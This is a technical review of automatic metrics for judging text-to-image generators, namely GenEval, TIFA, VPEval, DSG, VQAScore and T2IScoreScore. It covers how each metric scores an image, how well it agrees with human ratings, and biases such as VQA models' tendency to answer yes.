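The chosen graders beat CLIPScore in every category, though a tau of about 0.3 for shape, depth or complex prompts is still weak. With a single question about the whole prompt, BLIP's tau on colour was only 0.46, so much of the gain there came from asking separate questions. The weak result on complex prompts was partly due to the prompts themselves. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) found that 22% of a random sample of 100 were subjective or contradictory. One described a jagged zigzag nestled between "the smooth curve and the curved line".

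### How GenEval grades an image

Ghosh and colleagues wanted to grade counts, positions and colours with one chain of existing models, without retraining the grader or the generators. They made the 553 prompts in their benchmark, GenEval, by filling templates with the names of the 80 kinds of object in COCO.

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop |
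| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a bicycle |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a yellow bicycle and a brown dog |

Suppose a generator gets the last prompt in the table and draws a yellow bicycle with a brown dog to its right. (The numbers for this picture are invented.) The grader first runs Mask2Former, a segmenter trained on COCO photographs, which also returns boxes and confidence scores. It finds a bicycle at 0.97, a dog at 0.95, a second "dog" at 0.41 that is actually the first dog's head, and a "cat" at 0.12. The confidence threshold is 0.3, so the grader discards the cat. At least one bicycle and one dog remain, so both objects count as present.

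In the two-object task, the image would pass at this point. Extra objects don't cause a failure in that task, so a picture of three books and two laptops passes when the prompt is "a book and a laptop".

Attribute binding also requires the colours to be right. The grader crops the picture to the bicycle's box, paints every pixel outside the bicycle's mask grey, and gives the result to CLIP. For each of ten colours, it averages CLIP's text vectors for three phrases, such as "a photo of a yellow bicycle" and "a photo of a yellow object". Here yellow has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the cropped picture and orange 0.25, so the bicycle counts as yellow. The grader classifies the dog as brown in the same way, so the image passes. Grey is not one of the ten colours, partly so that the grader can use it for the background.

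When a picture contains two coloured objects, the grader agrees with people much more closely if the objects are cropped and masked. Without either step, its agreement with people on attribute binding was no better than chance (a kappa of 0.01). Cropping alone raised kappa to 0.33, masking alone to 0.47, and both together to 0.49.

Suppose the prompt for the same picture had been "a photo of a dog right of a bicycle". The grader compares the centres of the two boxes and requires the dog's to be further right by at least a tenth of the boxes' combined width. If the bicycle is 400 pixels wide and the dog 240, that minimum is 64 pixels. The dog's centre is 380 pixels further right, so the image passes. For "above" and "below", the rule uses heights instead of widths. Ghosh and colleagues added the minimum distance because annotators did not regard merged or nearly coinciding objects as being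 to one side of each other.

For "a photo of two dogs", the threshold rises to 0.9, which removes the box around the dog's head. The count is then one, and the image correctly fails. At 0.3, the count would have been two and the image would have passed. Mask2Former often returns extra boxes like this when an image contains several objects of one kind, and the higher threshold raised kappa on counting from 0.37 to 0.65. Ghosh and colleagues used their human labels to choose both the threshold and the minimum distance, but agreement stayed at about 82% when they checked each setting on held-out labels.

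In every task, each image gets a yes or no, with a reason for any no. A generator draws four images per prompt. Its overall score is the average of its six task scores, so drawing a bench counts as much as getting two objects and their colours right. The best generator in the original study, IF-XL, scored 61%. No generator scored above 15% on position.

### How well GenEval agreed with people

The human study by Ghosh and colleagues covered 1,200 images, 400 each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and a search tool that retrieved real pictures from the web. For each image, five annotators answered questions about the number, colour and position of the objects, and rated how well the image fitted its prompt. The 6,000 annotations cost $3,600.

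GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80% after Ghosh and colleagues tuned a pass mark for it on each task, using ViT-H/14, the best of the four CLIP models they tried. Their table also includes ViT-B/32, which CLIPScore originally used.

| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore, ViT-H/14 | CLIPScore, ViT-B/32 | Between annotators |
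|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 60.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 81.1% | 85.4% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 72.3% | 85.3% |
| All images | 83.4% | 79.8% | 77.3% | 87.8% |

The paper highlights a 22-point advantage in counting over CLIPScore with the older ViT-B/32. The advantage is 9 points over CLIPScore with ViT-H/14, the version behind the 80% in the headline comparison. ViT-H/14 did better than GenEval on three of the six tasks (single objects, two objects and colours).

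On position, GenEval's agreement with people is 14 points higher than that of CLIPScore with ViT-H/14 and 3 points higher than with ViT-B/32. The 14-point gap probably overstates the difference. GenEval passed about 8% of position images from the three sources and agreed with people on 82% of those in the human study. If the images in that study were typical, a grader that failed every position image would have agreed with people at least 74% of the time. CLIPScore would fail every image if its pass mark were high enough, yet with ViT-H/14 it agreed with people only 68% of the time. So the pass marks were evidently not the ones that give the highest raw agreement.

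The comparison changes again when agreement is measured by kappa. On colours, GenEval's kappa was 0.45 and CLIPScore's was 0.23, although CLIPScore had the higher raw agreement. On attribute binding, GenEval led by about 7 points in raw agreement, but the kappas were close, at 0.49 for GenEval and 0.47 for CLIPScore. The evidence for the detector is strongest on counting.

All five annotators gave the same verdict on 860 of the images. GenEval agreed with them on 91% of these and CLIPScore on 87%. Combined with the overall figures, these rates imply agreement of roughly 64% for GenEval and 62% for CLIPScore on the other 340. Many of the errors were therefore on images that people also found hard to judge, but GenEval also got about 9% of the clear cases wrong.

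GenEval also scored all three image sources lower than people did: 35% against 42% for the retrieved pictures, 50% against 57% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 61% against 72% for IF-XL. The gap was largest for IF-XL, the best generator, as one would expect of a grader that mainly errs by rejecting correct images. GenEval still ranked the three sources correctly, but they were far enough apart to make this an easy test. CLIPScore could not separate IF-XL from another generator, SD-XL, which GenEval scored six points lower than IF-XL. Ghosh and colleagues collected no human verdicts on SD-XL, so the study does not show whether that gap was real.

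### Known blind spots

Objects with holes can mislead the colour check. Mask2Former sometimes includes the holes in the object's mask, so the background visible through them is not painted grey with the rest. If the yellow bicycle stood on a lawn, the grass between its spokes could lead CLIP to label the bicycle green, and a correct image would fail.

Overlapping objects of the same kind are hard to count because the detector may draw one box around two of them, and so count three huddled sheep as two. The confidence threshold of 0.9 removes surplus boxes but doesn't split merged ones. It can also make the undercount worse by discarding a half-hidden sheep detected with only 0.8 confidence.

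Mask2Former misses objects that people recognise at once in clip art and other simple drawings, because these look unlike the photographs in its training data. All the prompts ask for "a photo of" something, which should help, but generators don't always produce one. A generator that tends towards illustration will lose points unfairly.

Relations such as "under" are hard to check with bounding boxes because a box covers more than the object itself. In an image of a dog standing under a table, for example, the table's box might be 600 pixels wide and 400 high, including the space between the legs. The dog's box, 350 by 300, lies entirely inside it, and its centre is 50 pixels lower. GenEval requires a difference of 70 pixels, a tenth of the boxes' combined height, so it does not count the dog as below the table. T2I-CompBench also fails the image because the boxes' IoU is 0.44, above its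 limit of 0.1. VISOR has no minimum distance and passes it.

Ghosh and colleagues don't list this case among GenEval's failures, and they found that the minimum distance had little effect on overall scores. Their prompts use "below" and pair objects at random, so few require one object to be inside the outline of another. The problem grows with more natural prompts. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) concludes that metrics based on box centres are often inaccurate in complex scenes.

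GenEval is also limited by its detector, Mask2Former, which recognizes only COCO's 80 kinds of object. GenEval can therefore count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands.

### The case for inspectable parts

Besides agreement, Ghosh and colleagues argued for GenEval on the grounds that its verdicts can be explained. When GenEval fails a picture, it reports a reason, such as a missing dog or a bicycle that came out green, and anyone can check that reason against the boxes and masks. There is no simple way to find out why CLIPScore gives one picture 0.31 and another 0.27. The reasons GenEval recorded showed that IF-XL tends to put the first object in the prompt on the left whatever the prompt says, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 swaps the colours of two objects more often than IF-XL does. They also showed that GenEval itself has trouble with holes and clip art.

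*TIFA* (2023), a grader that asks a VQA model questions about the image, also splits its verdict into parts. Ghosh and colleagues argued that a bounding box and a confidence score for each object are easier to check than a VQA model's answer.

Their second argument was that each part can be replaced. A better detector can take Mask2Former's place without any change to the colour check, and nobody has to retrain a model on simulated scenes as Cho and colleagues did. The code is also public and the models are free to download, so two laboratories that grade the same images should get the same verdicts. Human annotators are slower and more expensive, and a second group may judge differently.

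GenEval's lead of less than four points over CLIPScore is only a modest reason to trust its scores more, and on tasks other than counting the lead depends on the CLIP model and the measure of agreement. Even if the two had tied, GenEval would still have the advantage that its results can be inspected, because a developer cannot learn what went wrong from a single score for the whole image. The weakness of this argument is that the human study tested GenEval's verdicts and not its reasons. If GenEval failed an image for a fault it did not have and missed the real one, the study would count that as agreement. Ghosh and colleagues did confirm the two generator faults by looking at the images, so GenEval's reasons were good enough to reveal large patterns.

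Replacing a grader's detector also changes every score, so new scores can't be compared with published ones until someone grades all the old images again. Researchers have mostly chosen to keep scores comparable. In November 2026, almost a year after Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval was off by up to 17.7 points, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still used it with the original Mask2Former.

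## 2023 and 2024: graders ask questions about the image

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog sleeping to the left of a wooden sign that reads OPEN". GenEval's chain of models could detect the dog and check that it is brown, but it could not detect the sign, because the only signs among COCO's 80 object categories are stop signs. It also has no rule for deciding whether a dog is asleep, whether a sign is wooden or what text is on it.

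A detector that accepts any object name solves only the first of these problems. *TIFA* lists activities, weather, materials, shapes and sizes among the things detector-based graders left out. Its benchmark has 4,081 prompts, about half of them captions of real photographs, and 25,829 questions for checking the images. About a third of the questions concern activities, places, materials, shapes and other attributes, rather than the objects, colours, counts and positions that GenEval checks.

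A VQA model can attempt any of these checks because each one is a question in ordinary language. The difficulty is choosing the questions and combining the answers, which four graders published in 2023 and 2024 did in different ways.

### Four ways to question an image

TIFA has a language model, GPT-3, write the questions. GPT-3 sees 15 worked examples, picks out the elements of a new prompt and writes two questions about each, with answer options. For "dog", these might be "is there a dog?" (yes or no) and "what animal is in the picture?" (dog, cat, bird or fish). A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone. If it disagrees with GPT-3 about an answer, the grader drops the question, which is probably unclear or wrong. When people checked 1,000 of the questions that survived, they found only seven unreasonable. Finally, a VQA model answers the questions from the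 image, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = eᵢ]

N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the VQA model's answer to question i, and eᵢ is the expected answer. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

The second grader, VPEval, keeps the detector but uses it only for some checks. It comes from Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023), in *Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation*, the same three researchers who had built DALL-Eval around a detector. A language model (GPT-3.5) reads the prompt and writes a short program, in which each line calls a suitable tool for one element. A detector checks objects, counts and simple positions, with help from a depth model for "in front of" and "behind". An OCR model reads text, and a VQA model handles the rest, such as actions and materials. Each check returns 1 for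 a pass or 0 for a fail, and the score is the average over all M checks:

VPEval = (1/M) Σ cₖ

where cₖ is the result of check k.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, returned to using a VQA model for everything, but changed the questions. Their method, DSG, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired it. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, turns each one into a yes-or-no question, and records which questions depend on which. "Is the dog brown?" depends on "is there a dog?", for example. If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", question i scores

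sᵢ = yᵢ × (the product of the scores of the questions it depends on)

and the image's score is the average of all the sᵢ. So if there is no dog, the question about its colour scores zero whatever the VQA model answers. The rule is needed because VQA models contradict themselves. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered that there was no car in a picture and then that the car was playing soccer.

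VQAScore, the whole-prompt grader from Lin and colleagues, needs no language model to write questions. Its score is the probability of a single answer:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

A VQA model calculates a probability for each possible next word before it produces one, so the grader can read this probability directly if the model's owner makes it available. OpenAI did not make these probabilities available for GPT-4 Vision at the time, which ruled that model out. Lin and colleagues also trained their own VQA model, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the image and the question influence each other. Many VQA models of the period processed the image first, so the question could not affect how they represented it.

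A generator might get everything in the example prompt right, except that it draws a brown cat asleep beside the sign instead of a dog. The answers below are invented and assume that the VQA model correctly answers that there is no dog, but gives the cat's colour when asked what colour "the dog" is.

| Element of the prompt | TIFA | VPEval | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
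| The dog is brown | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The dog is sleeping | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| There is a sign | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The sign is wooden | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The sign reads OPEN | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The dog is left of the sign | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 12/14 = 86% | 5/7 = 71% | 3/7 = 43% |

VQAScore gives one score for the whole prompt, without separate results for each part. It might return 0.08 for this image, which is a clear rejection but doesn't show that the animal is the problem.

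TIFA gives the highest score because the image loses credit on only two of 14 answers for the missing dog. In VPEval, the image also fails the position check because the detector has no box for a dog to compare with the sign's box. The VQA model still gives the image credit for the dog being brown and asleep. DSG removes all credit that depends on the dog.

DSG's score is probably the closest of the three decomposed scores to a person's view. *TIFA* had its human annotators rate images from 1 to 5 and count everything about a missing object as missing too, a rule that its automatic score does not apply. Under that rule, this image lacks four of its seven elements and gets a 2.

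### How well the scores matched human judgment

TIFA was tested on 800 images that five generators made from 160 prompts each. Two annotators rated each image. TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for the best of several methods that caption the image and compare the caption with the prompt. TIFA also gave real photographs higher scores than generated images when both were scored against the photographs' captions, a check that R-precision had failed.

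The result depended on which VQA model answered the questions. People answered 1,029 of the questions, and the five VQA models agreed with them on between 76.1% and 84.5%. The more often a model agreed with people's answers, the more strongly its scores correlated with the ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. The best model, mPLUG, took about 1.6 seconds per image.

On the same 800 images, VPEval's correlation was 0.57 and TIFA's was 0.56 when both used BLIP-2 as the VQA model. A version of VPEval that used BLIP-2 in place of the detector for most tasks reached 0.60, equal to TIFA's best result. Combining several tools therefore helped little on free-form prompts.

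It helped more on simple prompts that each test one skill. In the VPEval paper, Cho and colleagues had two experts judge 500 images made from such prompts, 100 for each of five skills.

| Spearman's correlation | CLIP similarity | BLIP-2 alone | VPEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Count | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Position | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Relative size | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
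| Text | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| All images | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

(The paper's text gives VPEval's overall figure as 0.67, but its table has 0.74.)

VPEval's biggest gain was on text, where it uses an OCR model. The detector did no better than BLIP-2 at counting and much worse at confirming that an object was present. When BLIP-2 replaced the detector for checks on presence, position and size, the overall correlation rose to 0.79. These figures are rough because there were only 100 images per skill. The figure for presence may be especially unstable because four of the five generators almost always drew a single object correctly.

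The DSG study found the same pattern with other models. Its best VQA model, Google's PaLI, matched human answers on only 14% of questions about whether the requested text appeared, because it answered yes for almost any image containing text. People found the right text in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the generator, while PaLI answered yes in 71% to 73%. On a set of prompts requesting text, adding an OCR model raised agreement with people across all questions from 60% to 67%. On a set requesting specific numbers of objects, adding a detector lowered it from 66% to 65%. An OCR model was therefore worth adding in 2023, but the case for a detector was weak once a good VQA model was available, even though counting was the detector's clearest strength in the comparison with CLIPScore.

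For DSG's main test, Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for the images from TIFA's study. DSG with PaLI reached a correlation of 0.57 with these ratings, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's questions with PaLI and 0.28 for CLIPScore. With another VQA model, Instruct-BLIP, TIFA's questions did slightly better than DSG's (0.46 compared with 0.44). These figures can't be compared with the 0.60 in TIFA's own study, because different people gave the ratings. CLIPScore's correlation was also lower with the new ratings than in TIFA's study, where it was 0.33.

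DSG's dependency rule barely changed the correlation, which was 0.570 without the rule and 0.571 with it. This is probably because an image with no dog already loses points for the dog, so removing the points for its colour seldom changes which of two images ranks higher. But the rule raised PaLI's agreement with people on individual questions from 65% to 74%, so it matters mainly to someone who reads the individual answers to find out what a generator got wrong.

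Cho and colleagues also tried leaving out the dependent questions instead of scoring them zero, which gave 71% agreement on individual questions. This would raise the cat picture's score from 43% to 75%, because three of the four remaining questions have the right answer.

All the correlations above concern how graders rank images, which is separate from whether their scores are at the right level. The DSG study showed this difference by having both people and PaLI answer its questions about images from three generators. The asterisks mark Google's own variants of two published models.

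| Share of questions answered "yes" | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Imagen* | MUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts: people | 59.1% | 66.2% | 63.1% |
| All prompts: PaLI | 80.5% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Counting prompts: people | 48.0% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Counting prompts: PaLI | 70.4% | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| Prompts by real users: people | 46.9% | 49.4% | 44.2% |
| Prompts by real users: PaLI | 89.7% | 91.1% | 89.7% |

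PaLI ranked the generators as people did overall, but its scores were about 20 points higher than theirs, and Imagen*'s lead over Stable Diffusion shrank from 7.1 points in the human scores to 3.4 in PaLI's. On counting prompts, PaLI reversed the order of all three generators, although the human scores were close enough for chance to explain some of this. PaLI and people differed most on prompts written by real users, which often lead to questions such as whether a city is "highly detailed". People disagree with one another about such questions, so the difference is not entirely due to PaLI's errors. A tendency to answer yes probably also contributed. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) suspected the same bias in TIFA and VPEval when they tested these graders independently in *What makes a good metric?*.

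Lin and colleagues tested VQAScore on several existing collections of human judgments and on a new one, GenAI-Bench. Graphic designers helped write its prompts, which involve comparison, negation and other kinds of reasoning. Three annotators rated the outputs of ten image and video generators on 527 of the prompts, for a total of 15,810 ratings. On the images, VQAScore matched human judgments on 63.3% of pairs and CLIPScore on 52.2%, by the measure from *Ties Matter* that also gives credit for ties. The researchers did not run TIFA, VPEval or DSG on this set.

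Although each VQAScore is a probability, the average score is not the share of images that are right. On the simpler prompts in GenAI-Bench, Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 0.78, but people gave it 3.1 out of 5, where 3 means several minor discrepancies from the prompt and only 5 means an exact match.

### Whether to split the prompt

The first argument for splitting the prompt into separate questions was a criticism of CLIPScore. *TIFA* argues that CLIP loses detail by reducing the whole image and the whole prompt to one vector each. If a language model turns the prompt into questions, the grader has to check small elements as well as large ones.

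Supporters of splitting also value being able to trace errors, as Ghosh and colleagues did for GenEval. In the DSG paper, Cho and colleagues point out that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, so the score is hard to interpret by itself, whereas "the dog is missing" means the same in any style. Answers can also be grouped by subject. TIFA's answers showed that Stable Diffusion was good at materials, animals and colours but weak on shapes, counts and positions, so a developer knows what to improve. VPEval also draws the boxes and text it found onto the image so that a person can check them.

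A list of questions is useful in this way only if it covers the prompt. Two experts examined VPEval's programs for 50 prompts and found that the programs covered 94% of the elements in the prompts. The individual checks they sampled were right 83% of the time. For DSG, experts broke 30 prompts into statements by hand. The automatically generated questions covered every statement, and 92% of the questions matched one.

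Some supporters of splitting prompts into questions criticized others' questions. Cho and colleagues judged that only 65% of TIFA's questions on the 30 prompts were unique, so some elements counted twice, and that 79% covered a single fact. For DSG, the figures were 98% and 97%. Only 4% of the questions from a third question writer, used in a grader called VQ2, covered a single fact. One of them was "A human is right to what?", which has several correct answers when several things are to the person's left, so an image could fail even if the VQA model answered correctly.

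Lin and colleagues went further and argued for keeping the prompt whole. They tested the question writers on harder sentences, such as "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". DSG's questions included "is the someone happy?", "is there another person?" and "is there a phone?". The answer to all three could be yes for a picture in which the caller is angry and the other person is happy, because none connects the mood to the phone call. For "the moon is over the cow", VQ2 generated a question about what part of the sun is above the cow, with "the moon" as the expected answer.

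TIFA also left out part of a prompt in which all but one of the paper airplanes fly on a curved path. Its questions covered the path of the airplanes in general but not the exception, so a picture with every airplane on a curve would pass them.

The main evidence for this side comes from Winoground, a collection of 400 sets, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The grader scores all four combinations and passes a set only if it prefers the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People pass 85.5% of sets, and random scoring would pass 16.7%. CLIPScore passed 7.8%, VPEval 6.3%, and VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 46.0%. TIFA and DSG, also using CLIP-FlanT5, passed 16.0% and 9.8%.

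The methods in that comparison differ in two ways. TIFA and DSG split the prompt into several questions and use the VQA model's plain answers, while VQAScore asks a single question and uses the probability of a "yes". Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by running CLIP-FlanT5 in all four combinations.

| Share of Winoground sets correct | Plain yes or no | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
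| DSG's questions | 9.8% | 28.3% |
| Whole prompt | 15.3% | 46.0% |

Keeping the prompt whole gave better results in both columns, but using probabilities made a larger difference. Plain answers are at a disadvantage on this test because if the model says yes to both captions, the scores tie and the grader fails the set, whereas probabilities of 0.91 and 0.88 are enough to choose between them. VQA models of the time often said yes. LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground for which the correct answer was no. Half the gap between DSG and VQAScore therefore has nothing to do with splitting the prompt, and a decomposed grader could close that half of the gap by averaging probabilities, as Soft-TIFA later did.

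The whole-prompt grader had a smaller advantage on simpler prompts. Lin and colleagues compared VQAScore and DSG, both using LLaVA-1.5, on three collections of images that people had marked as matching or not. VQAScore's AUROC was 82.2%, 70.6% and 79.4%, against 78.8%, 69.0% and 76.2% for DSG. On TIFA's 800 images, using the newer human ratings from the DSG paper, which grader did better depended on the model and the measure. With InstructBLIP, VQAScore agreed with people on 70.1% of pairs and DSG on 61.8%, but DSG had the higher linear correlation (0.63 against 0.59). With CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore did better on both measures.

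The two sides also used different kinds of prompt. DSG's questions covered almost everything in the prompts from TIFA's collection, which are mostly short descriptions. Lin and colleagues chose their examples of failure from Winoground, where the meaning depends on which person does what, and they noted that the older collections contain few such prompts. A question writer can therefore be reliable on TIFA's prompts but poor on Winoground's.

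VQAScore avoids badly written questions, but its scores still depend on how its question is worded. CLIP-FlanT5's Winoground score fell from 46.0% to 18.0% when the question ended with "correct or wrong" instead of "yes or no" and the grader took the probability of "Correct". Across sixteen versions that kept "Yes" as the answer, it scored between 40.8% and 46.5%. LLaVA-1.5 was more sensitive, scoring between 18.2% and 35.0% on the same versions.

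Tracing an image's errors to specific questions is only as reliable as the grader's answers. PaLI agreed with people on 74% of DSG's questions. At that rate, a seven-answer report like the one for the cat picture would contain nearly two mistakes on average, and a developer might try to fix a fault that the image doesn't have.

Lin and colleagues tested VQA models from 2023 and early 2024, so their results do not establish which method suits later models. Elfatairy and colleagues got the opposite result with the newer Qwen3-VL-32B and different prompts.

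## 2024: tests of the graders find weak use of the image

By early 2024, most of the evidence that TIFA, VPEval and DSG worked came from the researchers who had built them. Each team chose its own prompts and images, usually collected its own ratings, and reported that its grader beat CLIPScore. Even honest results of this kind can mislead, because a team tends to test its grader on the kinds of prompt it had in mind when designing it.

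Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) noted in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that TIFA's test collection had only five images per prompt and DSG's had one, so neither could show much about how well a grader tells similar images apart. They added that the ratings reflected taste as well as accuracy, since annotators may disagree about which of two mistakes is worse or mark an image down for being ugly.

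### Ordering images by their number of errors

To avoid both problems, Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore, a collection of about 2,800 images for 165 prompts, with 4 to 76 images per prompt. They arranged each prompt's images in a graph according to their errors. One prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit. Its graph starts with correct images and branches to images without fruit and to images with a blue shirt. Both branches lead to images with both faults. The test only compares images along paths where errors add up. It doesn't compare the images without fruit to those with a blue shirt, because which fault is worse is a matter of opinion.

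The ordering score is Spearman's correlation between the number of errors and the grader's score along each path, with the sign set so that 100% is perfect. A path on which every image gets the same score counts as zero. The separation score measures how well the best cut-off splits neighbouring groups on a path, such as the correct images and those without fruit. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other fall below that cut-off, the separation is 70%.

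The errors came from three sources. For some prompts, the researchers generated images from a deliberately faulty version, such as one that leaves out the teddy bear next to a Christmas tree. For others, they generated many images from one prompt and labelled the mistakes that occurred naturally. The remaining graphs use stock photographs, and the researchers wrote a prompt to fit one group of them.

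| | Ordering: all | Ordering: planted errors | Ordering: photographs | Ordering: natural errors | Separation: all | Separation: natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4% | 75.0% | 58.0% | 69.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| TIFA with LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5% | 79.2% | 62.8% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 76.5% | 80.2% | 65.1% | 71.6% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
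| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9% | 83.6% | 61.6% | 69.5% | 83.2% | 73.7% |
| DSG with mPLUG | 70.4% | 74.6% | 65.3% | 58.4% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | 76.2% | 80.1% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 79.0% | 85.1% | 70.7% | 62.0% | 84.2% | 71.9% |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6% | 82.6% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 84.2% | 76.6% |

Saxon and colleagues ran 14 versions of TIFA and DSG, including some weaker set-ups that the table omits. Ten beat CLIPScore on ordering overall, and 12 beat it on ordering for the photographs. Only four beat it on ordering for naturally occurring errors, the kind a benchmark has to catch, and the best of these led by 3.7 points. CLIPScore beat all 14 on separation.

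The ordering score is slightly biased against CLIPScore, and the separation score is more strongly biased in its favour. Saxon and colleagues note that graders that never give ties lose a little on ordering when images have tied error counts or tied human labels. For example, a grader that correctly orders four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors gets only about 95% if none of its scores are equal. The separation score measures how far apart two groups are, regardless of which is higher, and small groups look well separated even if the scores are random. For two groups of three images, random scores without ties give an average separation of 57%, whereas a grader that gave all six images the same score would get zero. T2IScoreScore has between three and four images per level of error, so CLIPScore's lead on separation is weak evidence that it detects errors better.

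CLIPScore still ordered natural errors about as well as graders that need up to a million times as much computation. This result may not hold for similar graders. ALIGNScore, which does the same calculation with a different image-text model, beat CLIPScore overall (73.9%) but scored only 62.6% on natural errors.

The choice of VQA model mattered more than Saxon and colleagues suggest. They describe diminishing returns, saying that replacing mPLUG with GPT-4V gained under 1% on natural errors, but their own table shows a gain of 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 points for DSG. Instructions also mattered. When they told LLaVA-1.5 to answer concisely, DSG's score for ordering natural errors fell from 70.0% to 54.2%.

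### Chance, photographs and prompt length

Ross and colleagues tested whether the graders' scores depend on the image as much as they should. They scored images that four generators made from COCO captions, along with the real photographs the captions describe. For TIFA, VPEval and DSG, they used Llama 2 to write the questions and BLIP-2 to answer them.

| | TIFA | VPEval | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
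| Random answers | 43.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 |
| GLIDE (lowest-scoring generator) | 64.7 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Real photographs | 83.0 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Highest-scoring generator | 85.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 |

Random answers score 43.1 on TIFA because a guess is right half the time on a yes-no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. GLIDE's TIFA score of 64.7 therefore looks better than it is, since it is only 38% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Random answers score lower on DSG because one wrong answer can lose the points for other questions. For example, wrongly answering "no" when asked whether there is a dog also loses the points for the dog's colour.

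All three graders scored real photographs about two points below the best generator's images, and CLIPScore ranked photographs below the images from three of the four generators. Earlier work had found the same problem with R-precision, but TIFA's developers had not found it with TIFA in their own study. Ross and colleagues suggest that photographs score lower because they show busier scenes. A generated image that contains little besides the things in its prompt may be easier for a VQA model to read.

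Ross and colleagues also found that scores fell as prompts got longer. For photographs, Spearman's correlation between score and prompt length was −0.45 for TIFA, −0.76 for VPEval and −0.74 for DSG. For one generator's images, the correlation with DSG scores was −0.94. They then tested three properties they called visual: how concrete the prompt's words are, how easily the words bring an image to mind, and how many of them name object categories from ImageNet. On the COCO captions, the scores' correlations with these properties were all between −0.17 and 0.24. Ross and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that the graders rely more on language than on vision.

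The correlations are poor evidence for that conclusion because all three "visual" properties describe the words of the prompt, not the picture. A right image and a wrong image for the same prompt have identical values for these properties, so even a perfect grader's scores need not correlate with them. But a perfect grader would give lower average scores on long prompts, because generators get more of a long prompt wrong. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores could come from the generator, the question writer or the VQA model. The lower scores on photographs with long captions are more informative about the cause. A longer caption does not make a photograph match it less, so these scores suggest that the grader makes more errors on long prompts.

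The correlations with length also look stronger than they are. Ross and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.04 with concreteness as statistically significant, but not a correlation of 0.29 with length. This is possible only if the length figure was calculated from far fewer data points, probably one average score for each prompt length. Averaging hides the differences between individual images. If the average score fell from 85% to 84% to 83% as prompts got longer, Spearman's correlation would be −1, even though length would be almost useless for predicting the score of any single image.

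The same problem affects the correlation between a grader's score and the number of questions it asks, which was between −0.92 and −0.97 on COCO. Ross and colleagues inferred that the question-writing step might be enough to predict the scores without the images. The correlation shows that average scores fall as the number of questions rises, but not that one can use the number of questions to distinguish a right image from a wrong one.

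### Yes-bias and answering without the image

Ross and colleagues' analysis of the questions gives much stronger grounds for concern. "Yes" was the expected answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes-no questions and to all of DSG's. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94% of the time. These figures imply that a program that always answered "yes" or chose the first option would score about 97% on TIFA and 100% on DSG without looking at an image. Those scores are higher than those of any generator or the real photographs.

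VQA models are known to be biased toward answering "yes". A "yes" to a question about a dog may therefore show that the dog is in the picture, or only that the model answers yes to most questions. A "no" is more informative. Because the expected answer is nearly always "yes", the bias mostly produces false accepts, which fits the DSG study's finding that PaLI answered yes about 20 percentage points more often than people did. Biases in the question-writing model and the VQA model can also reinforce each other. Ross and colleagues give the example of bears: if the first model often produces questions about bears and the second usually answers yes to them, an image would score well whether or not it showed a bear.

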